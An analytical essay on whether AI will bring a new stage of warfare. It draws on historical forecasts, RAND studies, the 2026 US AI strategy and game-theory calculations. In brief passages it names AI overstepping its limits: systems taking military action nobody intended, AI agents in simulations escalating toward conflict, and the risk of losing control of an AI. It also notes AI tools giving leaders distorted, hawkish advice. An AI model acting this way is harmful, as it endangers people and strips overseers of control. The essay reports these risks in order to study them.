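British leaders in the 1930s expected a new stage of war, and this made them more cautious. Many accepted a version of Douhet's theory that bombing cities would decide wars. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In 1937 official planners thought 60 days of German bombing might kill 600,000 people. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war.

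In September 1938, as Hitler demanded part of Czechoslovakia, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had flown home over London and imagined a German bomber on the same course. He concluded that Britain could not justify fighting a war then to prevent one later. In terms of Powell's model, he rejected a preventive war because he expected it to be so destructive.

The arms race gave Britain a reason to wait, because its radar stations and modern fighters would be ready within a year or two. Hitler, by contrast, told his commanders in November 1937 that Germany would have to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because other countries were rearming and German equipment would become outdated.

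Fear of bombers was only one cause of British caution. The army was small, the dominions were reluctant to fight, and memories of the last war were strong. Powell emphasizes Britain's uncertainty about Hitler's aims, which ended after Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. Days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote that he saw no way of "accommodating him". The government still feared bombing, and moved about 1.5 million people out of the cities in early September, but it declared war anyway. The fear probably delayed the war but did not prevent it.

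An exaggerated forecast can reduce the immediate risk of war, as it did for Britain in 1938. But delaying war also let Germany take Czechoslovakia's weapons and arms factories, and historians still disagree about whether Britain should have fought that year.

### The small invasion force in Iraq

The revolution in military affairs had nearly the opposite effect, because its proponents expected war to become quicker and cheaper. O'Hanlon argues in Defense News that their ideas influenced Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who tried to cut American ground forces severely and then insisted on invading Iraq with a small force in 2003. The United States had sent more than 500,000 troops to the Gulf in 1991, and it sent fewer than half as many in 2003. In February 2003 General Shinseki, who had started Future Combat Systems, told senators that controlling Iraq after the invasion would take several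 hundred thousand soldiers. Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, publicly dismissed the estimate.

O'Hanlon sees the same optimism before the Kosovo war of 1999, when proponents predicted that NATO aircraft could easily intimidate Serbian forces. NATO pilots flew above 15,000 feet to avoid air defenses, and spring clouds hid small groups of soldiers from them. He thinks a basic knowledge of sensors should have been enough to foresee this.

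The belief affected how the United States fought in Iraq more than why it invaded. The Bush administration justified the invasion mainly by the danger that Iraq would use or share weapons of mass destruction. This preventive argument rested on faulty intelligence about one country and did not depend on a theory of stages. The expectation of a cheap war probably made the argument easier to accept. A government that expected to keep 300,000 soldiers in Iraq for years might have decided differently, though nobody can test this.

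O'Hanlon had long disputed the idea of a revolution in military affairs, so he is not a neutral source, and he also blames political misjudgments for the errors. The forecast of a quick, cheap war was right about the invasion but wrong about the occupation, which the planners had treated as the easier part.

### Six routes from AI to war

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), by Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak of RAND, lists ways AI could lead to war. The last column of the table adds how much each depends on belief in a coming stage.

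| Route | How it could lead to war | Role of belief in a coming stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | A state gains military or economic strength and sees a chance to attack | Large, if leaders overrate the new strength |
| Preventive war | A state attacks before a rival gains a large advantage | Central, since the advantage lies in the future |
| Cheaper aggression | AI lowers the human and material costs of fighting | Large, since leaders act on the cost they expect |
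| Social upheaval | Leaders turn domestic anger against a foreign enemy | Small |
| Accidents | An AI system takes military action that nobody intended | Indirect, if haste puts unreliable systems into service |
| Distorted decisions | AI tools give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice | Indirect, if leaders trust the tools too much |

The four researchers think these routes are unlikely to start a major war directly. Leaders usually manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight can catch some errors. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry more about distorted decisions. They expect governments to use AI soon to help decide whether to go to war. People already tend to defer to a computer's recommendations, and Erskine and Miller think a perceived race for military AI strengthens this tendency.

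RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation on autonomous weapons, uses a game-theory model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. It finds that such weapons could make war more likely by improving the attacker's chance of success, reducing the economic cost, or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each is marginal. Robots also had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention, which moral arguments influenced most. The author finished it in August 2023, before cheap attack drones spread across the front in Ukraine.

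Preventive war is the route closest to Powell's model. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might attack to stop a rival from developing advanced AI, or to keep it for themselves. According to the abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. This fits the example above, in which the attacker is the stronger state and expects to lose its lead.

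The risk of an attack depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The study finds that the danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever is first (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warns that people who convince governments that AI will be immensely powerful may also make an attack more likely. That danger is smaller if they also explain how slowly armies usually absorb new technology, because leaders who expect a slower shift in power have less reason to attack.

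In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Mueller argues that what leaders believe about advanced AI matters more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching. A state might attack because it fears a disarming first strike that its rival could never carry out.

In the same collection, James Fearon explains that such a strike would be very difficult because nobody could test it realistically in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. He concludes that advanced AI will not let one state safely conquer another that has well-protected nuclear weapons. Leaders who share this view would be much less worried about falling behind and would have much more to lose by attacking. The United States considered crippling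 China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not attack before China's first test in 1964. It bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, in 2025 and 2026.

### Threats of sabotage

Nuclear weapons discourage open war but may not discourage covert attacks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build AI far better than humans at nearly everything, because the rival's lead could grow quickly. If 10,000 copies of an AI each did research at 100 times human speed, even a tenfold overall gain would compress a decade of progress into a year. They argue that a state expecting a rival to gain such a lead would try to disable the project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

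They expect attackers to escalate in steps:

1. Spies learn where the project is and how it works.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail.
3. Open cyberattacks damage cooling systems or power plants.
4. Missiles strike data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step means, build data centers far from cities and allow inspections. If these measures worked, no state would try for a sudden leap, and Powell's problem would not arise.

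Deterring a rival from building superintelligence requires a state to recognize a dangerous project in time, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the deterrence proposal assumes. A government that can't tell a dangerous project from an ordinary data center might attack a harmless site or overlook a real threat.

Attacks that require few resources are another problem. In the earlier example, stopping B's sudden leap would be worth 1.4 to A, the difference between offers of 3.0 and 1.6. If nuclear weapons ruled out open war and a cyberattack reduced A's payoff by only 0.02, A would gain on average from any attempt with more than about a 1.4 percent chance of success. The calculation omits retaliation, which might be severe, but Mueller points out that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish.

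Other proposals aim to reduce the pressure to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defenses against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops them first. A country that could recover from a rival's breakthrough would expect to lose less power, and so would have less reason to strike. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to show that shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation.

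Belief that a lead would be decisive can also make a state careless with its own systems. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of an AI if the alternative were falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

### Speed and reliability in the US strategy of 2026

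The American military has stated openly how it weighs speed against such risks. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, which he heads. He wrote that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and described the change as a race. His memorandum therefore claims that AI will bring a break with past warfare, that the change will arrive within a decade, and that whoever leads the race will gain an advantage.

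Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. The word could refer to AI systems that don't do what their users intend, or to offices that haven't yet agreed on a plan. His other orders are clearer:

- The newest AI models should be available to forces within 30 days of public release, and this will be a main criterion for buying them.
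- Test and evaluation appears among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring.
- A monthly board can waive requirements that do not come from legislation.
- Officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth said the War Department now treated barriers to efficient AI development as operational risks.

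One reasonable argument for this policy is that soldiers will always use outdated software if a better model appears every few months and approval takes a year. The strategy also calls for continuous field trials, with user feedback within days, which can reveal faults that a laboratory would miss. It calls for measures of mission impact and criteria for robust experiments, so Hegseth did consider whether the systems work.

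The strategy's public text sets deadlines and speed measures but no limit on errors. The 30-day target covers forces at every level, although a mistake in an office memo does far less harm than a mistake in choosing a target, and one of the strategy's projects extends from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Peacetime trials rarely include an enemy working hard to fool the software. The review of exercises without AI could remove the comparison needed to show whether AI helps. This resembles what Kuo found in the British army, where supporters of a new method explained away poor test results.

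Brundage warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow with the technology. No published evidence connects Hegseth's memorandum to the strike on the school in Minab seven weeks later, and the target data was out of date before he wrote it. But a department that treats testing as an obstacle has fewer chances to find such an error before it fires.

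## What the record can tell forecasters of advanced AI

Hegseth's memorandum describes AI as the next stage of war, and many forecasters agree. Most of the evidence so far comes from software that finds targets or helps steer drones. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work, including research. It could change war much more than current software has, and no past war shows how. Some forecasters place it in a sequence of stages, while others compare it with an earlier technology or ask how it would affect particular parts of war.

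### Numbering the AI revolution

In *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (winter 2017–18), Hoffman, a retired Marine officer at the US National Defense University, added two military revolutions to Knox and Murray's list of five. He counted the information revolution as the sixth, still under way. The seventh would be an "autonomous revolution" of robot swarms, automated weapons and machine learning.

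Hoffman also defined military revolutions as "uncontrollable, unpredictable, and unforeseeable" changes in politics and society. If that definition is right, nobody should be able to name the next one in advance. Hoffman was more careful in FPRI's *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War* (2019), writing that the seventh revolution "looms ahead of us enshrouded in fog and mist".

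*The Sixth RMA Wave* (Raska, 2020) argues that there have been five waves of enthusiasm since the 1980s for a revolution in military affairs based on information technology. None fully achieved its aims, because the ambitions exceeded the technology, budgets and skills of the time. Raska expects a sixth wave, driven by AI, to spread differently and to affect some countries far more than others. The five disappointments suggest poor odds for the next wave, but they are weaker evidence than five separate trials would be, because the waves were phases of one long debate that began with Soviet theorists and ended in American disillusionment.

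AI is the seventh revolution for Hoffman, the sixth wave for Raska and the third stage in China's doctrine. Doicariu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discusses it as the possible start of a sixth revolution in military affairs. Because these writers count different things, a forecaster cannot use their numbering to predict when the next stage is due.

Other writers define the new stage by its speed. In "hyperwar", AI systems would make nearly all the decisions in a battle because people think too slowly. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, argues that artificial general intelligence could make war faster than people can think, so that victory would depend on how well commanders had explained their intentions beforehand. The experiments in *AI as Strategist* suggest that AI agents trade dozens of moves a day and can spiral toward conflict even when they recognize the risk of escalation.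 This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from a few models and scenarios.

Faster decisions matter most when deciding takes up much of the available time, as in missile defense. A fleet takes about a week to sail 5,000 nautical miles at 30 knots, whether its orders took a day or a second to write. Hyperwar is therefore a more plausible forecast for cyberattacks and air defense than for whole campaigns.

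Advocates also claim that the new stage has already arrived. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, wrote in *Offset X Evolved* (2025) that the future of warfare was "already here", not five or ten years away. Its main example was Ukraine, where people still pilot most of the drones. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, many people now see the RMA of the 1990s as "rather mundane", while AI and hypersonic weapons seem about to bring the next break.

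### A short lead and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest claim about advantage. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, argues as follows:

1. AI will automate research, and billions of AI systems smarter than the best human scientists will work day and night.
2. They will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.
3. A lead of one to three years in AI will therefore become a lead of decades in weapons.
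4. The Gulf War shows what such a lead is worth. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.
5. The leader will therefore dominate everyone else, and could probably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them.

If a century of progress takes a decade, a one-year lead is worth 10 years of ordinary progress and a three-year lead is worth 30. Aschenbrenner puts the technological lead in the Gulf War at 20 to 30 years, so a one-year lead would fall short of it. He also thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. Six months would be worth only five years of ordinary progress, so he relies on a different argument, that the first superhuman systems could shut down a rival's forces by hacking.

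The calculation also assumes that an army can field new weapons as fast as AI invents them. If it could field them only twice as fast as normal, a three-year lead would be equal to six years at the normal rate. Aschenbrenner acknowledges "many frictions that could slow things down" but thinks the advantage would be decisive anyway.

The Gulf War is weak evidence for the fourth step. As Biddle argued, Iraq handled its modern equipment badly, so we can't tell from the war how much of the outcome was due to technology and how much to skill. The United States also had far better technology than North Vietnam and the Taliban, but won neither war. Aschenbrenner could answer that the United States could always have destroyed those enemies' forces in open battle. But then being able to destroy an army doesn't guarantee the desired settlement, as the war on Iran showed again.

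A lead in AI may also be hard to keep. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the algorithms or the finished models from poorly protected American laboratories. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals can copy the logic of publicly released models without breaking in, by training their own systems on those models' answers. This supports Krepinevich's view that leads are short. But if technology moved at 10 times its normal speed, a rival three months behind would trail by two and a half years of progress at the old pace, so a short lead would matter more than it used to.

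Some of Aschenbrenner's forecasts have had time to come true or fail. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the forecasts with dates attached more convincing for computing and energy than for political coalitions. Forecasters in the 1990s were similarly better at predicting sensors and computers than how organizations would respond. Lawfare notes that Aschenbrenner was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis, which is a reason to check the argument closely but not to reject it.

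### The four elements as a checklist

An earlier essay from CSET, the Georgetown research center, uses the theory of RMAs more modestly, to check which of Krepinevich's four elements are present for AI. CSET concluded that AI was "unlikely to fundamentally reshape military affairs in the near term". It thought AI might improve existing methods of finding and striking targets over the next decade or so without replacing them.

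| Element | CSET's assessment | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technological change | Fast but uneven; systems fail in unfamiliar settings | Much more capable general models, which an enemy can still mislead |
| Military systems | Many projects, mostly immature | AI in regular use for targeting, intelligence and planning |
| Operational innovation | Little | Trials of AI planning; new drone tactics that still depend largely on human pilots |
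| Organizational adaptation | None based on AI | New forces for drones and networks, but few signs of armies built around AI |

Military systems have changed most. Maven has been used against Iran. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version had reached full operational capability, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). About 550 people used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. An exercise shows that a headquarters can run the software, but not that the software gives good advice when an enemy feeds it false reports.

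There is less evidence for new ways of fighting. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system built courses of action, the alternative plans a staff prepares for its commander. Such a system may save a lot of time, but it automates a task that staffs already do. The change would be greater if headquarters of several hundred people shrank to a few dozen, who could then scatter and hide from drones.

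A paper on the website The Republic of Agora (2025) found that the Pentagon had no methodical effort to develop and test new operational concepts. It argued that this work is hard because a good concept depends on an accurate idea of future war and usually makes some existing weapons, and the communities that operate them, less important.

On this evidence, CSET's forecast has held up fairly well, because AI made the bombing of Iran faster without changing its basic method. Some of the signposts CSET suggested have done less well, including dependable testing methods and AI whose reasoning soldiers could understand, which it saw as signs that major change was becoming more likely. Hegseth's strategy lists testing among the obstacles to remove, and American forces used AI for targeting anyway. A government that fears falling behind may adopt a system before knowing how reliable it is.

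In its essay, CSET credits American superiority in carrier warfare to the way the US Navy organized its carriers. This is doubtful, because Japan massed its large carriers before the Americans did.

An army can also meet every condition on a checklist and still be wrong. The Pentomic division had a new technology, weapons that used it, a new concept and a new organization, but the US Army abandoned it within a few years. The checklist is therefore more useful for showing that a revolution is incomplete than that one has succeeded, and it gives no date or probability for a revolution.

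### Four competitions in place of stages

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six RAND colleagues ask how AI would affect the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and dispersed command, and cyber offense and cyber defense. They do not try to predict the next stage of warfare. Each of their answers can be right or wrong separately, which makes the forecast easier to test than a claim about a new age.

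#### Quantity and quality

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* reports RAND's main example. One side has 300 excellent autonomous jets, and the other has 950 cheaper drones. At equal numbers, the jets would shoot down nine drones for each jet lost. By Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

- Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

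The drones win, with √(902,500 − 810,000), or about 304, left. They lose 646 aircraft to destroy 300.

The two sides are evenly matched at 900 drones, so the jets would win if slightly more than 5 percent of the drones failed to reach the battle.

The result depends even more on squaring the number of aircraft, which assumes that every aircraft can find and fire at the enemy throughout the battle. If the jets could instead pick off drones a few at a time from long range, strength might grow only in proportion to numbers. The jets would then score 9 × 300 = 2,700 against the drones' 950 and win, losing only about 106 aircraft. Real air battles probably fall between these cases. In this example, the jets win if the exponent is below about 1.9, only slightly less than the square law's 2.

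The case for the drones is stronger when cost is considered. The RAND researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so the price of 300 J-20s would buy 1,410 drones. Under the square law, that many drones would beat any quality advantage below 4.7², or about 22. If strength grew only in proportion to numbers, they would beat an advantage below 4.7 but lose to a nine-to-one advantage. However, the expensive jets in the example are also autonomous and might cost less than a crewed J-20.

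Drones may also become more expensive. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* describes the long rise in the cost of American fighters and an Air Force program that aims to field thousands of cheaper uncrewed aircraft. If the robotic fighter's price rose by about 57 percent while the J-20's stayed the same, the number of robotic fighters that one J-20's price would buy would fall from 4.7 to 3. A nine-to-one quality advantage would then offset the drones' numbers. The RAND researchers warn the Pentagon against adding expensive features to each drone.

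The figure of nine comes from Germany's Me 262 jet, which had roughly a nine-to-one advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. RAND treats that as about the best a side can expect against a capable rival. That ceiling could be too low for advanced AI if the technology put a capable rival in a position closer to Iraq's in 1991. Even under the square law, the other side would need 10 times the numbers to offset a 100-to-one advantage.

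*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop et al., 2026) argues that masses of cheap drones could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. That is most plausible if the rival adapts slowly. If both sides buy cheap drones, the advantage may return to whichever side can make more, and China has the larger manufacturing industry.

#### Hiding and finding

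The RAND researchers expect uncertainty in war to persist, and perhaps to grow. They describe "fog of war machines", software that plans deceptions such as moving decoys, faking radio traffic and timing troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. An earlier article in War on the Rocks proposed the same idea. It added that an army could put signs of fakery into its genuine signals, so that the enemy would have no reliable examples for learning to tell real signals from fake ones.

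Suppose an army hides 20 missile launchers among 180 decoys, and the enemy's software classifies each object correctly 90 percent of the time. The software will flag 18 launchers and 18 decoys, so half the enemy's strikes will hit decoys. With 1,800 decoys, it will flag 18 launchers and 180 decoys, and only 9 percent of the strikes will hit launchers. If the software's accuracy then rises to 99 percent, about half the strikes will hit launchers again. Cutting errors tenfold roughly offsets a tenfold increase in decoys, so the outcome depends on whether it is cheaper to add decoys or improve the software.

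ScienceBlog also reports a mathematical argument that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because approximate methods often work well on ordinary cases and planning a deception can be just as hard. The better argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it does not have, which is a reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's forecast that better sensors could find every hidden nuclear submarine and missile launcher.

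Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports that officials who spoke to Defense One also expect AI to make the information environment less transparent. That forecast may have limits, since both sides in Ukraine see most movement near the front. Deception may work better for a few valuable launchers far behind the front than for infantry who have to cross a field under constant watch.

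#### Command and cyber defense

The RAND researchers expect commanders to keep setting goals and leaving local units to decide how to reach them. AI makes both levels more capable, but headquarters and units at the front still each know things the other doesn't. This argument is strong when jamming interrupts communications but weaker in missile defense, where every sensor may feed one reliable network.

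In cyber operations, AI is expected to help defenders by removing flaws before anyone uses the software, but most of the gain may come only when few flaws remain. If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99 percent. Removing 90 of the flaws still leaves a 40 percent chance, and the risk falls to 5 percent only when one flaw remains. Armed forces also keep old software for decades, and defensive AI systems give attackers new targets.

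Forecasters who treat the four competitions separately risk repeating O'Hanlon's mistake with robotics of missing what happens when fields combine. The Lanchester calculation, for example, does not account for the chance that one successful cyberattack could ground all 950 drones, which would probably run the same software.

### Why war is a hard place for automation

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay questions whether AI that succeeds in business will succeed in war. He starts from economists' division of a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. AI makes prediction easier, which makes data and judgment more valuable because they are used together with prediction. For example, a weather model can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

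Companies can supply AI with good data and clear judgment because they work within institutions such as shared standards, contracts and courts. In war, the enemy corrupts the data, and governments, generals and allies often disagree about the goal. Lindsay therefore expects armies that adopt AI to build more procedures and staff around it, and expects AI to work best on stable, well-defined problems such as supply and administration.

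Lindsay's main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program of the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. The program's designers had to guess what enemy decoys would look like, could not test the system under realistic conditions, and would have no time to repair it during a war of 30 to 90 minutes. Better AI could write more reliable code and prove that the code meets its specification, but the proof would not help if the enemy did something the specification left out.

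The bombing of the school in Minab fits Lindsay's theory closely, because faster software could not make up for old data and poor communication between offices. RAND's study of the PLA also fits, since most of the AI it found in use was far from combat.

Other evidence counts against the theory. Lindsay joked that war at machine speed was "just 10 years away, and it always will be", but Maven has since helped select thousands of targets in a war. He could reply that many of these were fixed sites in existing databases, which made the problem unusually stable. Ukraine is a harder case for him because he argued that wars are too rare and varied to supply good training data, yet Ukraine's defense ministry has video of hundreds of thousands of drone strikes. A long war can therefore produce data that a short one can't, at least for finding and hitting vehicles and soldiers.

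Lindsay also used a list of eight conditions under which machine learning works well, and thought war clearly eased only one of them, tolerance for error. Some of the others have become less restrictive, since current language models can handle many tasks that need long chains of reasoning and broad background knowledge, which the list rules out. Two conditions still matter a great deal, because war seldom gives clear feedback on whether a decision was right, and the enemy changes methods quickly. If AI speeds up that change, machine learning becomes harder to apply.

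Lindsay dismissed artificial general intelligence as "still just science fiction". His argument is therefore stronger for systems that only predict than for advanced AI, which might infer what a government wants and weigh the options itself. Military Strategy Magazine leaves open whether strategic judgment can remain exclusively human. Even if machines can exercise such judgment, a government would still have to decide how much authority to give them.

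### Would AI that does research shorten the delay?

Judging by electricity, AI's main military effects will come decades after its invention, unless AI itself does the work that made electrification slow. No earlier technology in the historical record could help invent its own uses.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), accept much of this. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on the technology's capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with verifiable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones.

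That distinction helps identify which parts of the delay AI could shorten. A computer can check a proof or a program quickly, and engineers can test a new missile seeker on a range, but only an enemy can fully test a new way of fighting. The table divides the 30 years that Kott and Perconti's figures imply for a major American program, about 10 for the science and 20 from concept to first use. The split within the 20 years is invented.

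| Step | Years now | Research and design 10 times faster | Everything else also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Testing and production | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Training and reorganization | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **30** | **16.5** | **9** |

Even if research took no time, the delay in this example would still be 15 years. This supports the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, because most of the remaining delay comes from factories, test ranges and organizations. Their view is still compatible with large changes, since cutting the delay from 30 years to 16.5 would upset many military plans.

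The remaining 15 years are not fixed either. Ukraine made drones its main weapon and created a separate service for them within about three years. Most of the technology already existed and the country was fighting for survival, advantages that a peacetime army lacks. The pace there also depended on organizations, but they moved many times faster than the American procurement system usually does. A government that believed it was losing a race might move almost as fast in peacetime, partly by skipping tests, but it would then discover problems in battle that the tests would have revealed.

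Advanced AI could also remove some organizational delays. Armies take years to retrain officers and overcome resistance from people whose careers depend on older weapons. A government could copy a trained AI planner thousands of times in a day, and the copies would have no careers to protect. If such systems ran new units from the start, existing units would not need to change first. Factories would still take time to build, leaders would have to be willing to hand over authority, and the enemy would respond. The historical record is most useful on the last two obstacles, and it gives little guidance on how long the whole process would take.

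*Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Europe study for the British government, reported "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects as one of its most important findings. A forecaster can still put numbers on that uncertainty. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of transforming war within 15 years if organizations set the pace as they have before, and a 70 percent chance if AI greatly shortens the delay. The first figure is close to the crude base rate from Krepinevich's list. Someone who thinks the second case is 20 percent likely should forecast 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70, or 30 percent. Someone who thinks it is 60 percent likely should forecast 50 percent.

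Much of the disagreement about AI and war is therefore about which case applies, and evidence should appear before any major war. If countries at peace begin to take new weapons from concept to regular use in five years instead of 20, without more failures, the case for a much shorter delay becomes stronger. If AI keeps advancing quickly while such programs still take 20 years, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are probably right.
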